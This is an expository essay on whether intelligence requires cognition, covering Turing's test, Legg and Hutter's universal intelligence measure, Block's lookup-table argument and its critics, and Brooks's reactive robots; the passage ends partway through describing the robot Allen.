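# Whether Intelligence Requires Cognition, and How Internal Reasoning Helps an Agent Foresee Danger and Avoid Loss

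## What intelligence, cognition and internal reasoning mean

Most definitions of intelligence describe a capacity to reach goals in many circumstances, including unfamiliar ones. Cognition is the internal process by which a system takes in information, stores it, transforms it and uses it to guide behaviour. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about how the two relate, especially about whether anything that behaves intelligently must also have the right sort of internal process. The distinction also matters for the more practical question of what an agent gains by working out the consequences of its actions before it acts.

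Suppose two robots carry post across the same office building every morning. One follows a fixed list of instructions: left at the lift, straight on past the kitchen, second door on the right. The other has a floor plan, compares the possible routes each morning and takes the shortest. On an ordinary day they follow the same path, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Then builders take up the floor of the corridor by the kitchen. If someone marks the hole on the floor plan, the second robot goes round it, but the first has no plan on which the hole could be marked.

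Whether both robots count as intelligent depends on how we judge them. If we consider only their behaviour on ordinary mornings, we have no reason to distinguish them. If we also consider what each would do on other mornings, we will rate the route-comparing robot higher, still without looking inside either machine. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced may distinguish them even when they act alike.

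### Definitions that mention only behaviour

A behavioural definition of intelligence covers only what a system does or would do, not how it does it. The best-known standard of this kind comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

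Turing did not offer his test as a definition of intelligence, though many writers treat it as one. He granted that a machine might fail because its thinking, though it deserved the name, was too unlike human thought. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he took passing the test to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and in a 1952 broadcast he said he did not want to give a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates four readings: that passing is necessary and sufficient for intelligence, that it is only sufficient, that it is a sign of intelligence unless something overrides it, and that it makes intelligence more probable. A single unintelligent system that could pass would refute either of the first two readings, but the last two can survive an exception.

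Turing's game also relies on human judges, who are unreliable. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and proposed that a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then replaced "disposed" with "able", since a paralysed or unwilling person may be intelligent without being disposed to reply. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Block made these changes so that he could attack the strongest form of the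 behavioural view, using an imagined machine that finds every reply in a stored list.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines took longer than that to reach this level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, cite a test of March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. They also cite harder achievements, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and conclude that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. Since their case rests on performance, a critic who thinks inner processes matter can accept every result and still reject the conclusion.

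Conversation is only one kind of task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent at all, and after collecting dozens of expert definitions they settled on this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

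- $\pi$ is the agent, a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which fixes in the same way how probable each next observation and reward is. Goals enter through the rewards: to achieve the goal is to collect as much reward as possible.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
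- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments that meet the limit on reward, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all of them, is the agent's universal intelligence.

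An environment of 10 bits thus has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones so that agents would, on average, benefit from using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all the rest.

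Averaging over environments also separates intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot him if he says yes in that round. Yes is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows, and a less intelligent player who says no survives by luck.

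Another of Legg and Hutter's examples compares an agent that relies on a table of past rewards with one that plans two steps ahead. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, for a small reward, or climb, for none. From the top it always slides down, which earns sixteen times the reward that resting would have earned on that turn. The first agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed its recent actions and picks the action with the highest estimated next reward. It stays at the bottom, except on the one turn in ten when it acts at random. The second agent adds its estimates for the next two rewards, so it climbs. Legg and Hutter rate the second agent as more intelligent, but only because it collects more reward over the whole range of environments. On the slide itself, an agent with the fixed rule "always climb" would do slightly better than the planner, since it would never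 act at random.

The formula has no term for anything inside the agent. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the scale runs from the simplest reactive agents up to optimal ones. Another weakness is that no program can compute the measure, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Scores also depend on the reference computer, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice can make any agent's score depend almost wholly on a single environment. Legg and Hutter concede that this choice can change how agents rank, but expect the effect to be minor if the computer is simple. The formula is best regarded as an exact statement of one idea of intelligence rather than a practical test.

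In *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general (appropriate in a variety of circumstances), flexible (it changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain), goal-directed (appropriate to goals the system plausibly has) and adaptive (it changes suitably in response to past dealings with the world). This excludes a system that succeeds once by luck, and also a program that only recognises objects in pictures, because its behaviour isn't general. Coelho Mollo accepts that the boundary is vague, because he is offering a working characterisation for scientists who study people, animals and machines, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He refers only to behaviour so as not to decide in advance which species or mechanisms can be intelligent, and he leaves it to research to find out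 how a system produces that behaviour.

### Broad and narrow senses of cognition

That further question usually leads to cognition, a word with at least two meanings. In the broad sense, which Coelho Mollo recommends, it covers most of the internal processes that help inform behaviour: perception, memory, habit and simple associative learning as well as reasoning. In the narrow sense, common in the philosophy of mind, it covers only conceptual thought, reasoning, planning and similar human strengths. The philosopher Susan Hurley called the narrow view the "sandwich picture", with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling. Coelho Mollo objects that this view leaves out automatic biases, routines and innate capacities, which cognitive scientists spend much of their time studying.

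If cognition is understood in the narrow sense, the definition of intelligence nearly settles whether intelligence requires cognition. Many people already use "intelligence" to mean more or less the same thing as narrow cognition, so they would answer yes before examining any system. A behavioural definition leads just as quickly to no, because Coelho Mollo's four features don't include concepts or plans, and perception, learning and habit might supply a fair amount of all four. The loosest sense of cognition is no better, because if any internal transformation of an input counts, trivial algorithms have cognition too, as Valentin Guigon observes in *Intelligence is easy; cognition is hard*.

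Guigon's usage lies between these extremes. He treats intelligence as competence, which an outsider can judge from results, and cognition as the internal organisation that explains those results. A person who remembers where she parked keeps some record of the car park's layout, updates it from what she sees and uses it to guide her walk. A cognitive account describes these steps, which an observer could not learn just from seeing that she found the car. Competence and rich internal organisation also do not always occur together. A simple statistical classifier may score well on a task with very little internal organisation, and a person with much more of it can score badly because of bias or lack of time.

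Coelho Mollo adds a third notion, rationality, which is narrower than the other two and involves meeting some standard of good reasoning or optimal choice. On his view, Deep Blue chose its chess moves rationally but was not intelligent, because it was competent only at chess. He stays neutral on whether every intelligent system is cognitive. Some theorists hold that the mark of cognition is the way living things maintain and organise themselves, in which case a computer could be intelligent without being cognitive. If the mark is computation over internal representations, as mainstream cognitive science holds, he thinks it more likely that all intelligent systems are cognitive.

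Cognition, in any of these senses, does not mean consciousness, because a system can store and use information whether or not it feels anything. Turing faced the objection that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote sonnets out of emotions it felt. He replied that nobody needs to solve the mysteries of consciousness before asking how a machine would do in his imitation game. Legg and Hutter also count consciousness as relevant only so far as it affects performance, though they do not deny that it exists.

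### Policies, models and plans

An agent's *policy* is the complete rule that maps what it has observed, and its goal if it is given one, to its next action. In a game where a player guesses how many heads will come up on two fair coins, "always guess one" is a policy, and the best one. The two post robots behave the same way on ordinary mornings, but their policies differ because a complete rule also covers situations that never arise. If the robot with the list had a separate entry for every possible obstruction, the two policies could be identical, and no behavioural definition could then distinguish the robots.

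A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something outside the system and guides action because it stands for that thing. A cleaning robot's stored mark for a staircase is a representation if the robot uses it to avoid the edge. A dent that the staircase left in the robot's casing also carries information about the staircase, but it isn't a representation because the robot doesn't use it. A *world model* is information that can be used to predict the result of each action in each situation. The rules of noughts and crosses are a small world model because they determine what any board will look like after any legal move.

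*Planning* is choosing an action by using a world model to work out what each option would lead to, as the post robot does when it compares routes on its floor plan. It is the main case of *internal reasoning*, which is any computation over represented possibilities before acting. A card player also reasons internally when she works out from the discards who must hold the ace. A *reactive agent* maps its present input to an action without internal reasoning, so it does not work out future consequences. A toy car that turns left whenever its bumper touches something is a simple example, and the robots that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s are far more skilled ones. Reactive agents may still have cognition in the broad sense, so showing that an agent does not plan does not show that it lacks cognition.

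### Three questions about intelligence and cognition

Arguments about whether intelligence requires cognition often run three questions together.

One question is about the concept of intelligence. Could a system that behaved faultlessly in every situation still fail to be intelligent because of how it produced that behaviour? Block says yes, and uses the term "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. Legg and Hutter say no. Thought experiments are a fair way to settle this question, however far-fetched the systems they imagine.

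They are much less useful for deciding whether any physically possible agent could behave intelligently across a wide range of circumstances without cognition. That depends on how much an agent can store, how fast it can work and how many situations it has to handle. Someone can consistently hold that a vast table of answers would be intelligent if it existed, and that no such table could ever exist. On this view, the meaning of "intelligent" does not include cognition, though every intelligent thing that actually exists may have it.

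Researchers can study how much cognition contributes to success through experiment and mathematical proof. The floor plan clearly helped the post robot on the morning of the building work, but that does not mean intelligence requires a floor plan. Coelho Mollo argues that highly general and flexible behaviour plausibly comes in part from representations that an agent can store, reuse in other circumstances and combine in new ways. For navigation or social life, something like a map or a branching tree may be enough, and simpler structures may support less flexible behaviour. He calls this explanation partial because the agent's body and the landmarks, tools and other agents around it also contribute.

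## The lookup-table argument that behaviour is not enough

The best-known argument against behavioural definitions of intelligence uses an imaginary machine that converses perfectly without working anything out, because someone has already written down every reply it could need. The mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy sketched the idea in 1956, remarking that a machine with a suitable dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's standard but would not fit our usual idea of thinking (Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). Block turned the remark into a full argument in 1981, and most later discussion starts from his version.

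### A machine with every conversation on tape

Block argues against a definition that he had himself repaired, which says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wanted it to survive the standard objections to behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just a matter of how one behaves or would behave. One objection is that behaviour depends on several mental states at once, so someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for it if she thinks it is axle grease. Another is that a perfect actor can hide a pain or fake one, and a third is that a paralysed person can be in pain without showing it. Such cases show that a system may be intelligent without acting intelligently, but not that it could act intelligently in every possible conversation without being intelligent, since it is hard to see how something with no intelligence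 could pretend perfectly to have it.

Replacing dispositions with capacities deals with the remaining cases. A disposition is roughly a set of facts of the form "if this input arrives, that output follows". A capacity adds a condition on the system's state, so the form becomes "if this input arrives and the system is in a certain state, that output follows". A paralysed person can still have a capacity in this sense. A strict behaviourist might not want to mention inner states at all, but Block allows the behaviourist to use them.

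His argument needs four premises:

1. If the definition is correct, anything that can reply sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. Only finitely many different conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a list could in principle hold a sensible reply for every point in every one of them.
3. A simple machine that searched this list would be able to reply sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks.
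4. Such a machine would not be intelligent.

If all four are true, the definition is false. Block imagines a large, well-funded team filling the list by picking out every string of sentences in which one party's contributions make sense. A nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the interrogator asked for nonsense. The team might keep the replies consistent by writing what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.

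The machine holds these strings on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types the fourth. Another version stores a tree instead. Every remark the interrogator could make has its own branch with one prepared reply, and each reply leads to branches for everything the interrogator could say next. The tree avoids a great deal of duplication, but Block considers it no more intelligent than the first version.

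The example does not depend on typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. A team could prepare a movement for each sequence and put the list into a robot. Nobody would deny that the Martians were intelligent just because their eyes worked this way, so the argument applies to intelligent behaviour in general.

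Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that at least one kind of inner process disqualifies a system from being intelligent, however well it behaves. It doesn't follow that all intelligent systems share some particular process. One machine might reason directly in English, while another might first translate English into a logical notation. If Martians differed from us in many such ways, we would be chauvinists to call them unintelligent. Block thinks his own machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with learning and general principles of problem-solving, but he admits he can't say much more. He compares his position to that of someone who rejects a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, and who can be right without having a better definition.

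The argument also does not show that intelligence requires cognition in the broad sense, because the machine arguably has such cognition. It takes in sentences, keeps track of the conversation so far and uses stored information to select a reply. If the machine is still unintelligent, intelligence requires more than this minimal cognition.

### Whether the machine really lacks intelligence

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He does not think this is true of every machine that people design. If the designers build in ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence is the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents helped to produce it. But when the string-searching machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of as a reply to that exact conversation.

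A two-way radio also transmits someone else's clever replies, and nobody credits the radio with them. But the machine has a capacity that the radio lacks, because once its tape is full, it can reply without a person hearing each question.

The machine's reliance on its programmers' intelligence can't fully explain why it has none of its own, though. Block accepts in a footnote that an identical machine might arise by cosmic accident, without any programmers, and he thinks it would be just as unintelligent. The machine therefore fails to count as intelligent because its processing is so elementary.

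Another objection is that Block has merely given the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block answers with a chess story, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board. In effect, the grandmasters are playing each other. Anyone watching would think Jones a genius until they learned his method. So our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that we can misjudge people's intelligence from their performance and correct that judgment when we learn how they did it.

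The chess story doesn't settle whether the lookup machine is intelligent. A behaviourist can agree that Jones is no genius, because a test with only one opponent would show that he can't play brilliantly. Shieber likens the relay to a known fraud in which an impostor passes a security check by forwarding each question to the real person and returning the answers. The lookup machine, however, has no accomplice during the conversation, and no change in the conditions of an hour-long test would expose it.

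Intuitions differ here, and Shieber explains why well. A cold has a hidden cause, so a schoolboy can fake one by coughing and complaining. But if someone has talked to you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to suggest that he is only pretending to be fluent. People who accept the lookup-table argument think intelligence is like a cold, while those who reject it think it is like fluency in Italian.

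In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) questions whether the machine is unintelligent at all. He supposes that someone has written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it has conscious experiences. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its beliefs and replying. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, so that an instruction to do something three times becomes the same instruction written out three times. The test lasts only an hour, so a compiler with unlimited resources could unroll the whole loop into a series of "if" statements covering every possible run of remarks, which would be the lookup table. No step changes what the program would type, and McDermott can find no plausible step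 at which an intelligent program would become unintelligent.

He also suspects that people focus on how the machine looks up an entry, when they should compare the whole table with a person. They picture a clerk who runs a finger down a list and understands nothing. But every computer fetches its instructions in a similarly mindless way, even one running an intelligent program, if such programs exist.

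Another of McDermott's arguments weakens his case. He denies that a table of replies recorded by actors would have a mind of its own. If one actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies live, that would plainly be cheating. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors stayed one remark ahead by recording a reply to everything the judge might say next, or if a larger crowd stayed two remarks ahead. He sees no point at which a longer delay would turn the recording into a mind. But a compiler that unrolls Aunt Bertha's loop into a table must also work out her reply to every possible run of remarks in advance. If the actors' table only transmits the actors' thinking, it is hard to see why the compiled table would do more than transmit the program's. The two sides disagree about whether the thinking has to happen after the question arrives or can all happen beforehand, and neither has an argument that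 would persuade someone who started with the opposite view.

### Whether the machine's behaviour is faultless

One can also accept that the machine is unintelligent but deny that its behaviour is as good as a person's. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On this view the example supports a version of behaviourism, because we could judge the machine unintelligent from its behaviour alone.

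This works only if the programmers couldn't remove the fault in the behaviour by enlarging the table. Some faults are easy to remove. A machine with old tapes can't discuss this morning's news, but Block says the programmers could keep updating the tapes or have the machine imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who wouldn't know the news either. McDermott points out that if every remark has one fixed reply, judges who compare notes will discover that they all received the same answers. The programmers could store several replies and let the machine choose among them, or treat the whole series of interviews as one long conversation.

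A harder objection is that the machine works only for a test of fixed length. If it stores hour-long conversations, it cannot reply after the hour ends. Block replies that a suitable machine could exist for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too, since few could pass a test that lasted ninety years and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred.

A critic may answer that death, boredom and a full memory interrupt people's conversations, but their way of conversing has no built-in end. A person with unlimited life and memory could go on for ever, whereas the lookup table would still run out. Block agrees, but says the critic has conceded the argument. To describe what a person could do with unlimited memory while the rest of her mind stayed the same, we have to distinguish her memory from her language processing and her motives. This requires a theory of inner mechanisms,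 which a purely behavioural definition can't include.

He also imagines programmers who keep adding to the tape for ever, staying ahead of the conversation without hearing any of the questions. This machine could converse indefinitely, but he thinks it would be no more intelligent than the original. The example shows that unlimited length alone won't satisfy someone who finds the one-hour machine unintelligent, and it gives a critic who finds that machine intelligent no reason to change his mind.

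### How large the table would be

The table would be too large for anyone to build. Block starts from an old estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version needs only one reply to each remark, so if the interrogator contributes half the sentences, the number falls to about $10^{750}$, which is still far too many.

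Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about the concept of intelligence, which an imaginary counterexample can refute. Defining a bachelor as a man who lives alone would be wrong even if every man who lived alone happened to be unmarried. Block adds that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, and the tapes could then fit into a space the size of a human head.

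The reply succeeds against a behavioural definition of intelligence, but not everyone who judges intelligence by behaviour is trying to define it. Coelho Mollo expects his working characterisation to fail in a few contrived cases, and he thinks this does no harm if it works for actual animals and machines and for realistic future ones. He also doubts that our intuitions about such outlandish machines deserve much weight. McDermott reports a similar argument from Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing needed to claim only that whatever does well in his game in the actual world thinks, so a machine that can't exist in the actual world is no counterexample. Both responses leave the conceptual argument unrefuted but make it irrelevant to anyone assessing a real system.

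A smaller example shows where the enormous numbers come from. Suppose that an agent receives one of 10 possible observations at each step and acts for 20 steps. A lookup-table agent needs a row for every history it could meet: 10 rows for the first step, 100 for the second, and so on. With $b$ possible observations and $n$ steps the total is

$$N = b + b^2 + \dots + b^n = \frac{b\,(b^n - 1)}{b - 1},$$

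which comes to about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ rows here. The agent's own actions add nothing to the count, because the table already fixes them. At one byte per row the table would fill about a hundred million one-terabyte drives, and each further step would multiply it by ten. A rule that uses only the present observation needs 10 rows, however long the agent runs.

Many tasks need something between these extremes. Suppose the observations are digits, and the agent must say at each step whether the digits so far add up to an even number. The ten-row rule fails because the answer depends on earlier digits. But an agent that remembers whether the last total was odd or even can match the full table's answers with only 20 rows, ten for digits that follow an odd total and ten for digits that follow an even one. Twenty rows are enough because two histories whose totals are both odd or both even require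 the same answers to whatever digits follow.

René Descartes raised a similar difficulty in the seventeenth century. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls reason "a universal instrument" that can be used in all kinds of situations, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough organs to act as we do in every situation in life. This is a sound objection to lookup tables, but it doesn't apply to a machine like the odd-and-even agent, which handles a vast number of histories with a few rules.

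McDermott calculates that a lookup table for conversation would have to be far larger than the one in the example with digits. He limits the judge to 500 characters per remark and requires most of the words to come from a list of 10,000 common ones, but still counts about $10^{367}$ possible remarks. The observable universe contains only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ Planck volumes, the smallest volumes that have meaning in present physics, so it could not hold the replies to even the judge's first remark. A conversation of fifty exchanges would need more than $10^{17{,}500}$ entries.

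Block suggests ways to shrink the table without making the machine intelligent, such as limiting its vocabulary to 850 words, having it imitate someone bored and inattentive, or using a modest number of trees with some of Weizenbaum's tricks added. He admits that these only postpone the explosion in the table's size. McDermott has a more basic objection. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name. A programmer can replace them all with one set of branches and a storage location for the name the judge gives. But a program that stores a fact and retrieves it when relevant is no longer purely a table. Making enough changes like this to fit the program into a real computer would amount to serious research in artificial intelligence, and nobody could then take it for granted that the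 result was mindless.

Shieber calculates how long a conversation a lookup table could cover if it filled the universe. He allows one bit for every Planck volume, which gives about $10^{184}$ bits, and rounds this up to $10^{200}$. Each character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, so a text of $n$ characters has roughly $2^n$ likely versions. A store of $10^{200}$ bits therefore runs out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at normal speed. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1000}$ times as many bits, the table would fail in under five minutes.

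Shieber also rejects the suggestion about infinitely divisible matter. Work on quantum gravity implies that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. From this limit, he estimates that the universe can hold about $10^{120}$ bits.

However, a judge sees only the conversations that take place, and a small table might happen to contain them. Shieber compares the problem to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at it at random. If a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of remarks, the probability that it will do well on more than three quarters of $k$ randomly chosen sequences is at most $e^{-k/16}$. This is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000 tests. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of the conversations nobody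 has tried, and a table could not store that many. The calculation assumes that the judge's questions are unpredictable. A machine that faced only stock questions could pass with a much smaller table.

In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, put the limit into a formula:

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

- $t$ is the longest conversation, in seconds, that a complete table can cover.
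- $r$ is the radius of the store in light-seconds, a light-second being the distance that light travels in one second.
- $\alpha$ is the number of bits that a store with a radius of one light-second could hold.
- $\beta$ is the rate at which speech carries information, about 16.7 bits per second.

Making the store larger hardly helps, because the length of conversation it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. Each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by $2^{16.7}$, or roughly 100,000. Time also limits the store, since a reply is useless if it is too far away for a signal to bring it back before the test ends. Once Shieber accounts for this, the age and size of the universe no longer affect the answer.

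| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The universe, with one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older, at the same density | 37.2 seconds |
| The largest store from which a reply could arrive in time, at the same density | about 27 seconds |
| A store the size of the Earth, at the same density | 25.2 seconds |
| A store with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

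A test this short, Shieber argues, is not a Turing test at all.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the table for a different purpose in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He supposes that two people never exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges would be finite, so in principle a computer could use it. Therefore, no theorem about what computers cannot compute can show that a machine must fail Turing's test. Anyone who thinks that machines must fail has to argue that they would need too much time, memory or program code. Aaronson considers the speculation that nothing much better than the astronomically large table is possible, and finds no compelling evidence for it. There is now strong evidence against it, because GPT-4.5, which passed for human in the March 2025 test,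 runs on hardware that fits in a data centre.

The case against the table only compares the number of rows with the number of places to store them, so it requires no unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute. It is much harder to determine how small a program could be and still pass a long test. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have little prospect of proving a minimum, since they can't yet prove even simpler and better-defined conjectures of the same sort. Counting thus shows that a physically possible system that can handle any long conversation must work out its replies from a store far smaller than the set of possible conversations, but it doesn't show how the system does so.

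### Whether compactness amounts to cognition

If no real system can be a lookup table, a behaviourist might add a condition about size to the definition of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed this to Block in 1978. In Shieber's version, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. He denies that the condition is arbitrary, because it is a precise way of requiring that the system has not memorised its answers.

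Block thinks the amendment concedes his point, because how much a system stores and how it searches that store are facts about its inner processing. Someone who says that two systems with identical behaviour may differ in intelligence because one relies on an exponentially large store has accepted that how behaviour is produced matters to intelligence.

He is right about the definition, but Shieber's claim is about evidence. Shieber grants that a mindless machine could conceivably pass the test, and that intelligence requires some condition on how the machine works, but argues that a long enough test lets us discover from outside whether a system meets the size condition. A doctor can diagnose an infection from symptoms without believing that the infection consists of symptoms. Intelligence can likewise depend on inner processes while behaviour remains excellent evidence of it.

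Block also thinks that the size condition faces a dilemma. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth until the test is over, some version of his machine may qualify. If it has to avoid such growth altogether, human beings may fail, because our own minds may use methods that would become unmanageable on long enough tasks. Shieber avoids the dilemma by requiring the system to cope with conversations longer, in bits, than the logarithm of its storage capacity. Suppose that a brain has $10^{14}$ connections and that each stores ten bits. The base-2 logarithm of its capacity, $10^{15}$ bits, is about 50, and speech carries 50 bits in three seconds, so people easily meet a condition that a complete table can't.

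It is less clear whether every compact system that passes must also have something like a mind. The usual argument that it must began as a reply to the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and argued that the person understands nothing. Critics replied, as Aaronson recounts, that Searle invites us to picture something as simple as a lookup table. To explain how a small, efficient program could converse about anything, we would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument very interesting but hesitates to endorse it, because it would mean that of two programs with exactly the same inputs and outputs, one could be conscious and the other not because of their size.

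In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) restates the critics' reply using a much simpler task than conversing in Chinese. He argues that even adding twenty ten-digit numbers correctly requires the right mental qualities. A book with a separate entry for every possible list of numbers would need $10^{200}$ entries, so no such book could exist. A book of practical size would have to explain a procedure for adding, such as working column by column and carrying digits. Someone who learned to follow that procedure would be doing addition, even if she didn't know the name for it.

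The example shows why compactness is a reason to expect internal structure. The short book works because its procedure uses the structure of numbers, which are written with the same ten digits in every column. Coelho Mollo mentions that representations similarly let a system keep a compressed version of what it has perceived, with the details that matter for its behaviour. An agent that handles many situations from a small store must reuse what it has stored, and representations that apply in more than one situation are an obvious way to do so.

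But a compact system may have very little going on inside it. The odd-and-even agent represents one fact about the past and does nothing anybody would call reasoning. Block offers more elaborate examples. One computer predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It could continue for a decade with the same equations and apparatus, without needing an exponentially growing store, but Block doubts that it would be intelligent. Another computer would deduce your replies from a complete theory of your psychology. He suggests that this machine would simulate your thoughts without thinking them, though Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far. If a program goes through a step-by-step counterpart of someone's reasoning, it is hard to say what is missing.

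The boundary between a table and a computation is also unclear. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a black box that has given the right outputs for a hundred inputs, each a billion bits long. A plain table of those inputs and outputs would take up at least 200 billion bits, so a much shorter program inside the box can't be a plain table. It might still be a compressed one, which raises the paper's question of how far a table can be compressed before it stops being a table. For example, the 20-row agent that finds the parity of a string of digits can be described either as a drastically compressed table or as a small program that keeps a running total.

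Compactness is therefore good evidence that a widely competent system processes information in some organised way, but it doesn't show how rich that processing is. A compact system doesn't even need memory. In the example with ten observations, the smallest agent has ten rows and responds only to its current observation. How much intelligent behaviour such an agent can produce depends on how much of the information it needs is available in its surroundings when it acts.

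## Agents that act well without internal models

An agent can often get most of the information it needs from its surroundings. Someone crossing a busy station doesn't memorise where everybody is standing, because she can look again. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme on this observation and defended it in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Most mobile robots of the time read their sensors, built a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. If somebody shifted a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Brooks thought a robot should use the world as its own model, checking its sensors again instead of relying on a stored description of earlier readings.

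Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old, and organisms spent most of the time since then becoming good at moving and sensing their surroundings. Writing and expert knowledge go back only a few thousand years. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and react. But the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty, since it also depends on when a trait became useful, so his robots are better evidence.

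### A robot made of layers

Allen, the first of these robots, had wheels and a ring of sonar sensors. Brooks gave it three layers of control, each a small network of very simple machines that sent one another short messages. No central part collected the information or chose between the layers.

In the *avoid* layer, sonar measures the distance in each direction about once a second. One machine checks whether anything lies dead ahead and, if so, sends a message that stops the robot. Another treats every echo as a force pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The machine adds up these forces, and if the total is large enough, the robot turns in the direction of the combined force and drives off. With this layer alone, Allen sits still in the middle of an empty room, retreats when someone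 walks up to it and stops when something blocks its way.

The *wander* layer picks a random heading every ten seconds or so. It treats the heading as a pull, adds it to the pushes from the sonar, and sends the resulting direction to the wheels in place of the avoid layer's command. Allen now roams the room but still steers around the furniture.

The *explore* layer waits until the robot is idle and then looks for open space in the distance. It blocks wandering while it looks, since the observation would be useless if the robot moved. It then sends a heading towards the open space. The sonar pushes may force Allen off course, so the layer also tracks the robot's actual movement and corrects the heading.

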